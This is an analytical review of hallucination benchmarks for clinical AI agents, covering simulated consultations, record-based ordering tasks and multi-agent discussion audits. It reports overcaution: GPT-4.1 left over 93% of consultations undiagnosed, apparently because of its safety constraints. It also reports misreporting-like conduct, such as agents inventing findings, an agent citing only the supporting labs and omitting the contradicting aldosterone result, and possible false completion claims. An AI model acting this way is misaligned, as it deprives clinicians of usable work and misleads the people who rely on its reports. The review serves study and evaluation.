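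In REFLECTOOL, the paper's namesake method, the model proposes two possible actions at each step and picks one, guided by notes on how each tool worked in earlier tasks. This check raised the average on the three text tests further, to 62.43. The LongHalt score rose to 66.75, still below the 70.75 that the agent reached without tools.

### General models, medical models and reasoning

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks. Med-HALT contains seven tests, three of reasoning and four of memory. In a memory test, the model might have to give a medical paper's title from its identification number. An agent with a search tool could look that up in a single step, so a poor score on such a test is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a patient's record.

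The median share of replies without a hallucination was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for models trained specifically for medicine. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reports 97.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.9% for its medical model, MedGemma. These results don't show that medical training causes hallucinations, because the medical models in the first version of the study were compared with much more capable general systems. Two of the medical models had 13 billion parameters and were built on Meta's early LLaMA models. A fair test would compare one model before and after medical training.

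In that first version, Kim and colleagues scored replies with Med-HALT's points system, which awards 1 point for a correct reply and deducts 0.25 for a wrong one. If $a$ is the share of correct replies, the average score is

$$S = a - 0.25(1-a) = 1.25a - 0.25$$

The models therefore rank in the same order with the penalty as they would by accuracy alone. The penalty is also the same for an unnecessary refusal as for an invented answer, although a refusal usually causes a delay for the patient and an invented answer may lead to the wrong treatment.

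Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced hallucinations, with moderate but consistent gains in the newer models. This fits the improvement in Qwen2-72B when it could write out its working before replying. Retrieving medical literature was less reliable, because some models had trouble reconciling the retrieved text with what they had learned in training. Retrieval worked better in another study that the same review describes, where a small Llama model with retrieval did better on 150 urology questions than a much larger one without it.

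Physicians then checked model replies about published case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and list possible diagnoses. For each false passage, the physicians recorded the type of hallucination and its risk on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (catastrophic). They attributed more than 64% of the hallucinations to faulty reasoning and the rest to gaps in knowledge. If that holds for agents, access to the patient's record will prevent fewer errors than hoped, because an agent can retrieve every date in a chart and still place a drug reaction before the drug was given. But the sample was only 20 cases, and the physicians agreed only moderately.

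Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians for *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* between September and December 2024. Of those who answered the question, 91.8% had encountered a medical hallucination. Some must have skipped it, since no whole number out of 70 gives 91.8%. Many respondents worked in regions with good access to AI. The survey is good evidence that clinicians encounter hallucinations outside the laboratory, but it can't be converted into an error rate, because someone who saw one false citation in a year counts the same as someone who sees a wrong dose every week.

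### Clinical summaries, scored by sentence

Unlike exam questions, summaries of consultations have no answer key, so reviewers have to compare them with the source sentence by sentence. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues did this in 2025 for the model-written notes mentioned earlier. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%. According to the software vendor Respan, they classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

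With hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences and 44% of those rated major, about one sentence in 155 contains a major hallucination. If errors are independent, that would affect around 18% of 30-sentence notes. A fifth of all hallucinations appeared in the plan, the section that lists what staff should do next, where a single reader could turn a false sentence into an order. The study did not track whether this happened, so it shows how many errors could have caused harm but not how many did.

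*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 analysed the risk to patients, and only two tested a model on data from outside the institutions or populations used to develop it. The range is too wide for a single hallucination rate to describe medical summarisation well.

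An overall score can also conceal whether a model used the patient's record at all. Suppose two models each support 87% of their claims. One might have read the evidence carefully, while the other mostly wrote what is typical of such patients and happened to be right. To separate them, Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, compare each model's output with and without the evidence, using otherwise identical prompts. If $h_0$ is the hallucination rate without the evidence and $h_1$ the rate with it, the index is

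$$\text{HDI} = \frac{h_0-h_1}{h_0}$$

Suppose both models have an $h_1$ of 13%. If the first model's $h_0$ is 65%, its index is 0.8, meaning the evidence removed four fifths of its hallucinations. If the second model's $h_0$ is 15%, its index is only 0.13. The second model will look just as reliable until it is tested on an unusual patient, such as the one in the kidney example whose eGFR was 28. An agent that skips the lookup and assumes a normal value will be right about most people, so it will score well on a test full of typical patients.

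### Scores in 2026

In ordinary health conversations, the best models now make few statements that a fact check can refute. In February 2026, Wizwand's benchmark tracker, *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu*, listed refuted rates of 2.37% for GPT-5.2-High and 2.45% for Baichuan-M3, a Chinese medical model. Training that rewarded Baichuan-M3 for factual accuracy roughly halved its rate, from 4.68%. The tracker lists another 2% to 3% of the two models' output as uncertain, and some of that may also be false.

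OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, made 71% fewer incorrect health statements than the company's models had two months earlier, according to gentic.news. The site also reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. The number of false statements that still reach them depends on the starting rate, since a 71% drop could mean a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%.

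OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* also describes GPT-5.5 Instant as similar to the company's strongest models at the time on a set of health tests. These include HealthBench Professional, on which the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 in July, according to LLM Reference. The physicians who wrote the scoring criteria also gave credit for completeness, clear communication and sending people to a doctor when necessary. A model can therefore lose points without stating anything false, so the score does not mean that 39.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were hallucinated.

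Harder questions produce much higher rates. For *MHB*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added traps, such as an invented tumour index, to conversations from the original HealthBench and to published case reports. The best model they tested, Claude 4 Sonnet from 2025, had a hallucination rate of 29.1%, and the worst reached 59.0%. Newer models would probably do better. Part of the gap with the 2.37% also comes from the scoring, because Lu and colleagues calculate the rate as the share of criteria that a reply fails to meet. In one of their examples, the criteria include discussing the patient's kidney function, so a reply that leaves this out gets a higher "hallucination" rate even if everything in it is true.

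Specialised treatment decisions are difficult even without traps. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, published in July 2026, tested six models on the treatment of acute ischemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain. The mean hallucination rate was 33.6% when a model worked alone and 20.6% when several agents divided up the work. Omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. This is evidence against a simple version of the compounding argument, because the multi-agent set-up involved more intermediate work but produced fewer false statements in its final answers.

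Errors could still spread in such systems. In one case from the study, the output identified the relevant patient details, then added hallucinated content and reached the wrong recommendation. Dividing the work among agents could prevent some errors without stopping the rest from spreading. To find out, researchers would have to score the messages between the agents as well as the final recommendation.

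*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (October 2026) scores the reasons a system gives for its answer. It breaks each explanation into separate claims, then judges every claim and every pair of claims. On exam questions, it checks them against a human-written explanation of the correct option and retrieved medical texts. The method can therefore find hallucinations in the explanation of a correct answer, which an ordinary exam score would miss. The paper tests four systems with each of four models on three tasks of 200 items, for 9,600 outputs in total.

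### Refusing or asking for more

Models are still poor at recognising when they lack the information to answer a medical question. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) notes that in AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, the medical part had the lowest recall (the share of those questions that models declined). Models also remained overconfident when researchers removed necessary details from clinical multiple-choice questions.

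Training a model to refuse more often creates the opposite problem. If a share $u$ of real questions is unanswerable, and a model answers a share $a$ of the answerable ones correctly and declines a share $b$ of the rest, its overall rate of correct responses is

$$(1-u)\,a + u\,b$$

With $u = 0.1$, a model that refuses everything is right 10% of the time, despite a perfect score on LongHalt. For Qwen2-72B on long records, the same formula gives an accuracy of about 80% without tools and 62% with them. Almost all of the difference comes from the answerable questions. The unanswerable ones may still deserve more weight than their share of the questions, because an invented laboratory value can do more harm than a missed answer.

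Clinicians usually have more options than answering or refusing. *Ask Before You Diagnose* therefore tests models on psychiatric notes that reveal information gradually, and distinguishes between asking for clarification, diagnosing and abstaining. An agent has still more options. If a patient needs an antibiotic and the record contains no recent eGFR, the agent could search older results, ask the doctor or request a blood test. LongHalt would give it full marks for simply saying that the value is missing, which is safe but doesn't get the patient treated.

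### Where in the trajectory the error began

Single-answer tests allow useful comparisons between kinds of task. The tool-using Qwen2-72B failed about 43% of MedHalt-Rht questions and 75% of MedVQA-Halt questions, so assuming the same error rate $p$ for every step of an agent's work is a poor approximation. But neither figure is an estimate of $p$ in normal use, because researchers wrote the questions to provoke hallucinations and each failure may result from several steps.

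Liao and colleagues publish two trajectories that show how much a final score leaves out. The question was whether a small, well-differentiated liver cancer counts as clinically early cancer, and the correct answer was no. Two agents built on the same model began with the same literature search, and neither found a direct answer. One then fell back on general medical knowledge and answered "maybe". The other recognised that its search had been too broad, added the words "clinically early cancer" and found a paper that answered the question. The score records one failure and one success. From the trajectories we can also see that both agents hit the same problem at the same step, and that one recovered by searching again. (The paper it found had the same title as the question, which makes this an unusually easy recovery.)

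In the kidney example, three agents could all correctly reply that the record contains no recent eGFR. One might have searched properly, another might have searched the wrong patient's record and found nothing, and a third might have ordered the full dose based on an invented value before discovering that the record held none. A test like LongHalt would give all three the same mark. *MedBench v5* (2026) argues more generally that fixed question-and-answer tests provide limited evidence about safety in real clinical workflows.

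Scoring only the answer can even help an error spread. REFLECTOOL stores trajectories that end in a correct answer and shows them to the agent as examples on similar tasks. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a correct result doesn't guarantee a correct process. If an agent invented a value and still chose the right option, REFLECTOOL would store that trajectory as a success, and the agent could repeat the faulty step in later tasks.

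## Simulated consultations: how often agents invent findings

In a consultation, the doctor has to ask for facts that an exam question would give in one message. An agent that doesn't ask for them can invent them. Simulated consultations are useful for detecting this because researchers know exactly what the agent asked and what it was told.

### How AgentClinic works

*AgentClinic* (2024) divides each case among four agents. The doctor agent runs on the model under test and starts with little more than the aim of the consultation. The patient agent has the history and symptoms. The measurement agent has the examination findings and test results, and releases them on request. The moderator has the correct diagnosis and compares it with the doctor's at the end. The doctor agent has up to 20 turns to question the patient or request tests, and must then give one diagnosis in its own words.

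The cases come from US licensing exam questions (the MedQA set), records of real patients at a Boston hospital (the MIMIC-IV database) and image-based case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4 sorted the facts of each case into a template, which the researchers checked by hand. A reviewer can therefore spot invented findings fairly easily by comparing the agent's reasoning with the facts it obtained.

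The simulation is only moderately realistic. Three clinicians rated sample dialogues from 1 to 10, giving the patient agent an average of 6.7, the measurement agent 6.3 and the doctor agent 6.2. They noticed that the measurement agent sometimes left out values, such as when it returned only two from a complete blood count. The doctor agent could then make up the missing values. Halving the turn limit from 20 to 10 cut GPT-4's accuracy from 52% to 25%, while raising it to 30 lowered accuracy slightly. *Medmarks* (2026), a large suite of medical tests, includes the benchmark with the same default of 20 turns.

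### Counting the inventions

Liu, Carrero and colleagues ran the agent system OpenManus through 214 MedQA cases and 200 MIMIC cases. They manually reviewed its reasoning and dialogue and counted the patient replies and test results it had assumed. All three versions used Llama 4. The "assistant" version's prompt cast it as a physician's assistant and included worked examples meant to discourage hallucination. The "tool" version's prompt added encouragement to use tools, mainly web search, when unsure. In every version, another call to Llama 4 turned the agent's output into dialogue and was meant to filter out anything invented.

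| Cases | Version | Inventions | Consultations with an invention | Inventions blocked | Consultations with an unblocked invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (214) | Original | 728 | 208 | 532 | 149 |
| | Assistant | 512 | 193 | 399 | 93 |
| | Tool | 461 | 205 | 367 | 77 |
| MIMIC (200) | Original | 788 | 198 | 574 | 138 |
| | Assistant | 520 | 193 | 440 | 60 |
| | Tool | 525 | 197 | 447 | 67 |

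The original version averaged 3.4 invented findings per MedQA consultation. Better instructions reduced the total by about a third, but almost every consultation still contained at least one.

The tool version also held longer consultations, averaging 9.2 exchanges in the MedQA cases compared with 6.5 for the original. It made something up about once every four exchanges, and the original about once every two. Its consultations therefore contained fewer errors on average despite being longer, because the instructions lowered the error rate per exchange.

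The counts also allow a rough check for contagion between errors, which would concentrate the inventions in some consultations and leave others clean. If inventions instead occurred at random, with an average of $m$ per consultation, the share of consultations with at least one would be

$$1-e^{-m}$$

For the tool version on MedQA, $m$ is 2.15, which gives an expected share of 88%. The actual share was 95.8%, so the inventions were spread more evenly than chance would predict. Perhaps the agent tended to make the same kind of assumption at a similar point in every consultation. This is some evidence against contagion, but it doesn't show whether the agent later reasoned from a value it had made up.

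Llama 4 held the same consultations without the agent software, but the researchers analysed hallucinations only in OpenManus. We therefore can't tell whether the agent software made Llama 4 invent more findings.

### What the filter caught

The study's abstract reports that safeguards within the agent filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations. This figure mixes two versions of the system, because it compares the 155 inventions that the paper says remained in the tool version with the 1,516 that the original version produced across both sets of cases. The tool version produced only 986 inventions before filtering. The paper's detailed counts also leave 172 unblocked inventions, not 155, which would make the overall reduction 88.7%.

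The filter's own catch rate in the tool version was

$$\frac{367+447}{461+525}=\frac{814}{986}\approx 83\%$$

Across the six rows of the table, the filter caught between 73% and 85% of invented findings. The rest of the improvement came from instructions that led the agent to invent fewer findings. A hospital that added only the filter to an existing agent should expect it to miss between one in seven and one in four invented findings, rather than one in ten.

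Even these catch rates may be too high. Liu and colleagues counted an invented finding as blocked if the doctor agent did not treat it as an established fact when talking to the patient. An agent could leave an invented potassium value out of the conversation and still use it to choose the next test.

They labelled all the other inventions "impacted on diagnosis", whether or not they changed the diagnosis, so the 149 affected consultations in the original version and the 77 in the tool version are not counts of wrong diagnoses.

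### Why accuracy did not fall

Accuracy did not differ significantly between consultations where an invented finding got past the filter and the rest. This is some of the most direct evidence against the claim that false statements do more damage in agents than in chat models.

The researchers suggest that invented findings may have prompted the agent to gather more information, which helped it. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a raised white cell count might order a scan to look for an infection. They didn't test this, but could do so by comparing what the agent requested after an invented finding with what it requested at the same stage of other consultations.

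I find it at least as likely that many of the invented findings were unimportant.

 

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, removed results from an agent's evidence and repeated the diagnosis. Without lipase and amylase, two enzymes that rise when the pancreas is inflamed, accuracy in patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference. In those patients, an invented sodium value would probably have been harmless, but an invented lipase value could have determined the diagnosis. Some invented findings may also have been correct by chance, and the agent may have dropped others when the real result arrived. The theoretical model represents this kind of recovery as $r$.

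The comparison was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the original version's MedQA consultations, 149 had an unblocked invention and 65 did not, and overall accuracy was 48.1%. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two groups is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{0.481\times 0.519\left(\tfrac{1}{149}+\tfrac{1}{65}\right)}\approx 0.15$$

Inventions could have lowered accuracy by ten percentage points without producing a significant result.

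Low accuracy makes the problem worse. The original version diagnosed only 24% of the MIMIC cases correctly, so invented findings could have spoiled few correct diagnoses. Even if they had spoiled one in five, accuracy would have dropped from 24% to about 19%, too small a change to detect in 200 cases.

AgentClinic also stops at the diagnosis, so the score may not fall if an agent invents a kidney test result that would lead to the wrong antibiotic dose at the next step.

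### Why GPT-4.1 scored 1.4%

The same study gave the models 862 difficult exam questions from MedAgentsBench. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered 28.8% correctly, the best result of any model without agent software. In the MedQA consultations, it scored 1.4%, or three of 214 cases.

GPT-4.1's low scores are weak evidence that it couldn't question a patient, because it rarely gave a diagnosis at all. When the image came at the start of the image-based consultations, it left 93.3% of the 120 cases unanswered, and four of the roughly eight diagnoses it gave were correct. When it had to request the image, it left 94.1% unanswered. The same problem probably explains most of its low score on the text cases (1.4%). Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-4.1's poor results to its internal safety constraints. A lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely cause, since the older GPT-4 scored 51.6% in the original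 AgentClinic experiments.

A model can also fail by not ending the consultation in the required way. In the *Medmarks* version, the doctor agent must declare its diagnosis with the words "DIAGNOSIS READY". MedGemma reached the turn limit in every consultation Liu and colleagues gave it, although it answered 16.4% of the hard exam questions correctly.

Llama 4 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 23.2% on the exam questions and 51.4% in the MedQA consultations. The exam set was unusually hard because it contained only questions that fewer than half of a panel of models had answered correctly. Accuracy also counts an unanswered case as wrong. The gap between the two kinds of test therefore reflects the choice of questions and each model's willingness to commit to an answer, as well as its skill at gathering information.

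### When several agents agree

In principle, several agents discussing a case could catch each other's invented findings. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works in six published systems. Most of them assign roles such as radiologist or surgeon to copies of one model. The copies analyse the case and comment on each other's views, and in most systems another copy then writes the joint answer.

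The researchers used multiple-choice questions from three text and three image datasets. They ran each system with four 2025 models per type of task, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, for a total of 14,400 cases. They had GPT-5.2 label failures in 720 discussion logs, and two clinical experts consolidated the labels into ten types. Gemini 3 Flash then audited each discussion for these failures at fixed points, without intervening.

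| Failure | Share of cases | Where it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a finding that the text or image does not support | 16.63% | 36.14% on the radiology set VQA-RAD |
| Repeating earlier views without rechecking the evidence | 98.42% | 100% in the system MedAgents and 99.96% in ColaCare |
| Playing a specialist without using specialist knowledge | 42.73% | 91.44% in HealthcareAgent |
| Accepting a view because of the agent's role | 28.76% | 49.44% in MedAgents, 10.6% in HealthcareAgent |
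| Changing the conclusion between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% | 47.14% in ColaCare |
| Overruling a correct minority | 5.11% | 7.42% on VQA-RAD |

Medical experts checked 400 of the auditor's judgments, including 200 that flagged failures. They rejected 48 of those flags and found only six failures that the auditor had missed. Agreement was weaker for unsupported findings, where the published score implies that the experts confirmed about 13 of 20 flags, so the 16.63% is a rough estimate. The 98.42% is probably less alarming than it looks, because repeating a correct view does no harm.

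Although the consultations with OpenManus showed no measurable effect on average, the repetition did do harm in one case. An agent looking at a pathology image chose the correct answer but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp and described the scene as an operation. The other agents repeated this description, and all of them eventually agreed on a wrong answer.

Image tasks were more vulnerable than text tasks. Agents accepted a view because of its author's role in 41% to 48% of cases in the image datasets and in fewer than 25% in each text dataset. Once one agent has described an image, the others can respond to the description without looking at the image again. Difficulty also mattered, as agents left contradictions unresolved in 11.93% of cases in MedXpertQA, a set of hard text questions, compared with 5.48% in MedQA, also a text dataset, and 12.00% in the image dataset VQA-RAD.

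Deference to roles also grew from 35.30% when the systems first combined the agents' views to 68.75% at the third attempt. Some of this increase may occur because later rounds contain harder cases, since systems such as MedAgents start another round only if the agents still disagree. Researchers could separate the effect of harder cases from the effect of additional rounds by putting every case through three rounds.

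Discussion between agents had mixed effects on accuracy, and many combinations did worse than a single model when that model was already strong. In the stroke study, where several agents produced fewer hallucinations than one, the agents divided up the work. Agents that all comment on the same question have less to add, and those in the audited systems could not order a test or search a record to settle a dispute. A clinical agent with access to the record could check it, so these failure rates may not apply to such an agent.

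### Real cases, from 2024 to 2026

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known test of information gathering before AgentClinic's consultations became common.

One study tested models on the records of 2,400 emergency patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The models received each patient's history and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans before giving a diagnosis.

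Three models based on Llama 2 scored between 58.8% and 67.8% when they received all the information at once. When they had to gather it themselves, their scores fell by 11 to 13 percentage points, to between 45.5% and 54.9%. Once every two to five patients, they tried to use a tool that did not exist. They often gave a diagnosis before ordering the necessary tests, and they had trouble telling whether a laboratory value was high or low even with the normal range beside it. Doctors scored 16 to 25 points higher than the models on a subset of 80 patients with all the information provided.

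Newer models do far better on the same patients. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026), Qwen-3.5, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers, reached 83.8% on the 2,400 cases. Adding a critic agent did not help on a related set of seven diseases, where accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it.

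Hager's group has since built a larger test with 10,000 cases and 19 diseases, which Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) describe in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*. On this test, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% when it gathered its own information. It scored 88.7% with all the information provided, but on the older set of four diseases, so the difference doesn't directly measure how much gathering information lowers the score. The small Qwen3.5 2B scored 51.3% on the new test, compared with 82.0% on the old cases with all the information provided. The agents in the new test also received a list of the possible diagnoses, which a doctor in an emergency department doesn't have.

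Faulty tool requests have become rarer. About 2% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's requests were malformed, or roughly one for every seven patients. Gemma 4 31B made about one malformed request for every 32 patients. Malformed requests aren't the same as the 2024 requests for nonexistent tools, but software can reject both automatically. When an agent makes up a blood result without calling a tool, there is no request for the software to reject.

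A correct diagnosis also does not prove that the agent looked at the evidence. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reasoned more, its overall accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.2%, but it ordered fewer tests. The share of pancreatitis cases in which it obtained a result from every relevant category of blood test fell from 78.7% to 47.1%. Only its reasoning could show whether it drew sound conclusions from the other findings or assumed what the missing results would show.

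Agents have also outperformed doctors in simulation. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA, an agent that questions a simulated patient and works in a copy of a hospital record system. On 311 cases, it diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians who had the same information. The researchers also found that the simulated patient's answers agreed with the documented history 99.3% of the time. This matters because a false answer from the simulated patient could mislead an agent that had invented nothing.

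In November 2026, Bao and colleagues reported 91.7% accuracy for a later version of MIRA running on Claude Sonnet 5, across 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. It got only 53.3% of the 21 pneumonia cases correct. Their own agent, Decision2Care, does not generate text. It assigns probabilities to fixed options, such as which test to order, and a program adds the recorded result to the evidence. The agent can misjudge a result, but it cannot add an invented one to its evidence. It scored 86.5%, about five points below MIRA with Claude Sonnet 5.

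These accuracy figures don't measure how often current agents invent findings, and the count by Liu and colleagues comes from a 2025 model. Repeating that count with current agents would also be a much better test of whether inventions affect diagnoses, because an agent that is right 90% of the time makes far more correct diagnoses that an invention could change. With 546 cases, a third of them containing an unblocked invention, the margin of error would shrink from 15 percentage points to about five.

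## Tests in which agents act on patient records

Record-based tests go further than AgentClinic's consultations, which end with a diagnosis. They give the agent a copy of a hospital record system with real patients' data. The agent can search for results and, in some tests, place orders. Most of these tests were designed to measure whether agents finish tasks, so the scores alone don't show much about hallucination.

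### From an instruction to a scored order

For *MedAgentBench*, Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) had two physicians write 300 tasks for a server holding the de-identified records of 100 Stanford patients. The server holds more than 785,000 entries, or nearly 8,000 per patient, so an agent has to search for what it needs. The agent has up to eight turns, and in each it sends a read or write request or finishes with an answer.

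One task tells the agent to check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, to order replacement potassium and a repeat blood test for 8 a.m. the next day. The agent also receives the current time, the hospital's codes for the drug and the test, and a dosing rule. The rule calls for 10 milliequivalents (mEq) of potassium for every 0.1 by which the level $K$ falls short of 3.5:

$$\text{dose} = 10 \times \frac{3.5-K}{0.1}$$

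If the latest level is 3.2, a correct run looks like this:

1. The agent requests the patient's potassium results, and the server returns a list.
2. The agent picks out the most recent value and calculates a dose of 30 mEq.
3. It sends a write request for a medication order, with the patient's number, the drug code and the dose.
4. It sends another write request for the blood test.
5. It finishes, and a program compares the contents of both write requests with a set of rules.

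MedAgentBench never carries out the changes agents request to patient records, so Jiang and colleagues didn't have to spend about 90 seconds restarting the server for every task. PhysicianBench carries them out, and its grader checks for a new order with the expected drug, dose range and frequency, ignoring orders that existed before the task began.

Either check would catch an agent that made up a potassium level of 2.9, because the agent would order 60 mEq of potassium. But if the patient's level was normal, an agent that skipped the lookup, assumed a normal level and ordered nothing would pass a check of the orders alone.

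### Wrong formats and unclear instructions

When MedAgentBench was released, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. It completed 85% of those that only required reading records and 54% of those that could require writing to them.

Many failures in the test were formatting errors rather than false statements. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid requests in 54% of cases, typically by wrapping the request in code formatting against the instructions. Another agent found the right value for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, but failed because it answered in a full sentence instead of giving only the number 5.4.

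Claude's success rate also fell as tasks got longer, from 100% with one step to 82% with two and 23% with three or more. The drop is steeper than compounding errors would produce if every step carried the same independent risk, since 82% over two steps would then imply about 74% over three. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on the longest tasks (63%) than on two-step tasks (46%). The kind of work required probably mattered more than the number of steps.

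A redesigned agent supports this reading. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a calculator, tools for formatting requests and answers, and instructions to plan before acting. The agent completed 91% of the original tasks. Some of the improvement may come from a different model, but much of the redesign dealt with formatting and arithmetic.

They then gave the agent a memory. After a failure, a model compared the agent's output with the expected result and wrote a short rule for next time. This raised the success rate to 98%, and to 96.67% on tasks with three or more tool calls. Before that, the agent had sometimes ordered the repeat potassium test for patients with normal levels, because it did not apply "if low" to the second half of the instruction. In another task, it had to order a new HbA1c test if the last result was over a year old, but the instruction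 did not cover patients who had never had one. The memory supplied the reading that the grader counted as correct. The first mistake is a misreading and the second is barely a mistake, and the agent did not make up anything about the patient in either case.

On 300 new tasks, the agent scored 88.67%. One task was to stop all drugs that can cause a particular heart rhythm problem. The agent cancelled one order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, but missed a second order in which the drug was named only in free text. If the agent then reported that it had stopped them all, its incomplete search would have led to a false statement in the chart. The benchmark would count one failure whether or not the agent made that statement.

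### Longer tasks with real orders

The tasks in PhysicianBench are much longer, with an overall average of 27 tool calls. Averages for individual models range from 16 for Claude Opus 4.7 to about 42 for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. Liu and colleagues list results for 12 models, although they give the number of agents as 13 in one version of their abstract. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single try, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%.

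To complete a task, an agent has to pass every one of its checkpoints, which number 670 across the 100 tasks. Some are program checks of the record. For others, a language model grades the agent's reasoning or its note against criteria that physicians reviewed. With an average of 6.7 checkpoints per task and an equal, independent chance $q$ of passing each, GPT-5.5's success rate would correspond to

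$$q^{6.7}=0.463 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx 0.89$$

An agent could therefore pass almost nine checkpoints in ten and still fail more than half the tasks.

Clinical reasoning accounted for about half of all failed checkpoints, but these failures were not necessarily hallucinations. In a closer comparison, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached wrong conclusions. More often, they were broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

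The comparison also provides some direct evidence that errors spread from one step to the next. Liu and colleagues attributed most failures in the written notes to errors earlier in the task, a pattern they label "cascade". They assigned the label by examining failed runs, so it doesn't establish that the notes would have been right without the earlier errors.

In one published run, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands were producing too little cortisol. Her doctors had diagnosed the secondary form, in which the pituitary gland fails to stimulate the adrenals, and attributed it to steroid eye drops and opioids. The problem list didn't include a cause, but the agent found a telephone note with the secondary diagnosis and called it "very informative".

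It then wrote that her condition was "most consistent with" the primary form, Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands themselves fail. As evidence it cited a high level of renin (an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure), sodium at the low end of normal and potassium at the high end. These results were all real, but the agent left out another result it had retrieved. Her level of aldosterone, a hormone that is usually low in Addison's disease, was not low.

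The treatment plan followed from the wrong diagnosis. People with Addison's disease often need fludrocortisone to replace aldosterone, so the agent recommended it. This patient didn't need the drug, which can cause fluid overload and raise blood pressure, and hers was already high. In the closing summary, the agent dropped the cautious wording and described her as having "primary adrenal insufficiency". It listed the lack of fludrocortisone as a "critical gap" in her care. After 44 tool calls, it had still not returned to the note that contradicted the diagnosis.

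The agent recommended the drug in a written plan, so a doctor could still have caught the mistake. But a doctor would have had little reason to check the recommendation, since every laboratory value the agent cited to support it was correct.

### What improves when the right tool is supplied

Agents in Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues' *MedCTA* (2026) answer questions about scans, pathology images and reports, but don't write to a record. They have five tools for jobs such as describing an image, reading the text in it or searching for information. Each of the 107 tasks comes with a reference trajectory, a sequence of two to four tool calls that clinicians have verified. Because the correct sequence is known, researchers can give the model the right tool at each step and let it fill in the tool's inputs and write the answer, which the other benchmarks don't allow.

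The table gives accuracy in per cent for the models with more than one result. A dash means that there is no published score.

| Model | Chooses its own tools | Receives the right tool | Answers directly, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.54 | 49.50 | 60.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.32 | 66.40 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.64 | 49.50 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.87 | – | 30.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.08 | – | 47.65 |

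Supplying the right tool more than doubled the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, which shows that early choices strongly affect the final answer. But a model that is given the next tool also can't stop too early or run irrelevant searches, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a false statement on later steps.

GPT-5.4 did best with no tools, which appears to be strong evidence that turning a chat model into an agent can make it less accurate. The likely cause is poor tool use more than compounding hallucinations. Across the 18 models, 64.2% of runs included a technical error in the exchange with the tools, and 99.2% used fewer tool calls than the reference. In 58.3% of failures, the first error was in the required format or the connection to a tool, and in 41.6% it was in the choice of tool. The first error was almost never a misread result.

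An agent that stops early can still hallucinate. One question was about the methods used to detect cancer in the sentinel nodes, the first lymph nodes a tumour is likely to reach, and the answer was in the image's labels. GPT-5.4 called no tools and named two common laboratory methods, only one of which matched the reference answer. The benchmark classes this as a premature answer, but it would also count as a hallucination under the definition used here, since the model presented a typical procedure as the one in the image.

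### When the chart cannot settle the question

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring hallucination, because the correct answer can be that the record doesn't settle the question. It tested 16 systems, each a model combined with agent software, on 750 cases from the MIMIC-IV hospital database. The cases cover 25 kinds of audit question about completed hospital stays, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, consults a library of guidelines and chooses one of four verdicts: yes, no, lack of data or medically ambiguous. If the record contains only one kidney result after the scan, and it is normal, the correct verdict is lack of data, because a later result might have been worse. The case is medically ambiguous if the patient is on long-term dialysis, because the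 usual thresholds don't apply.

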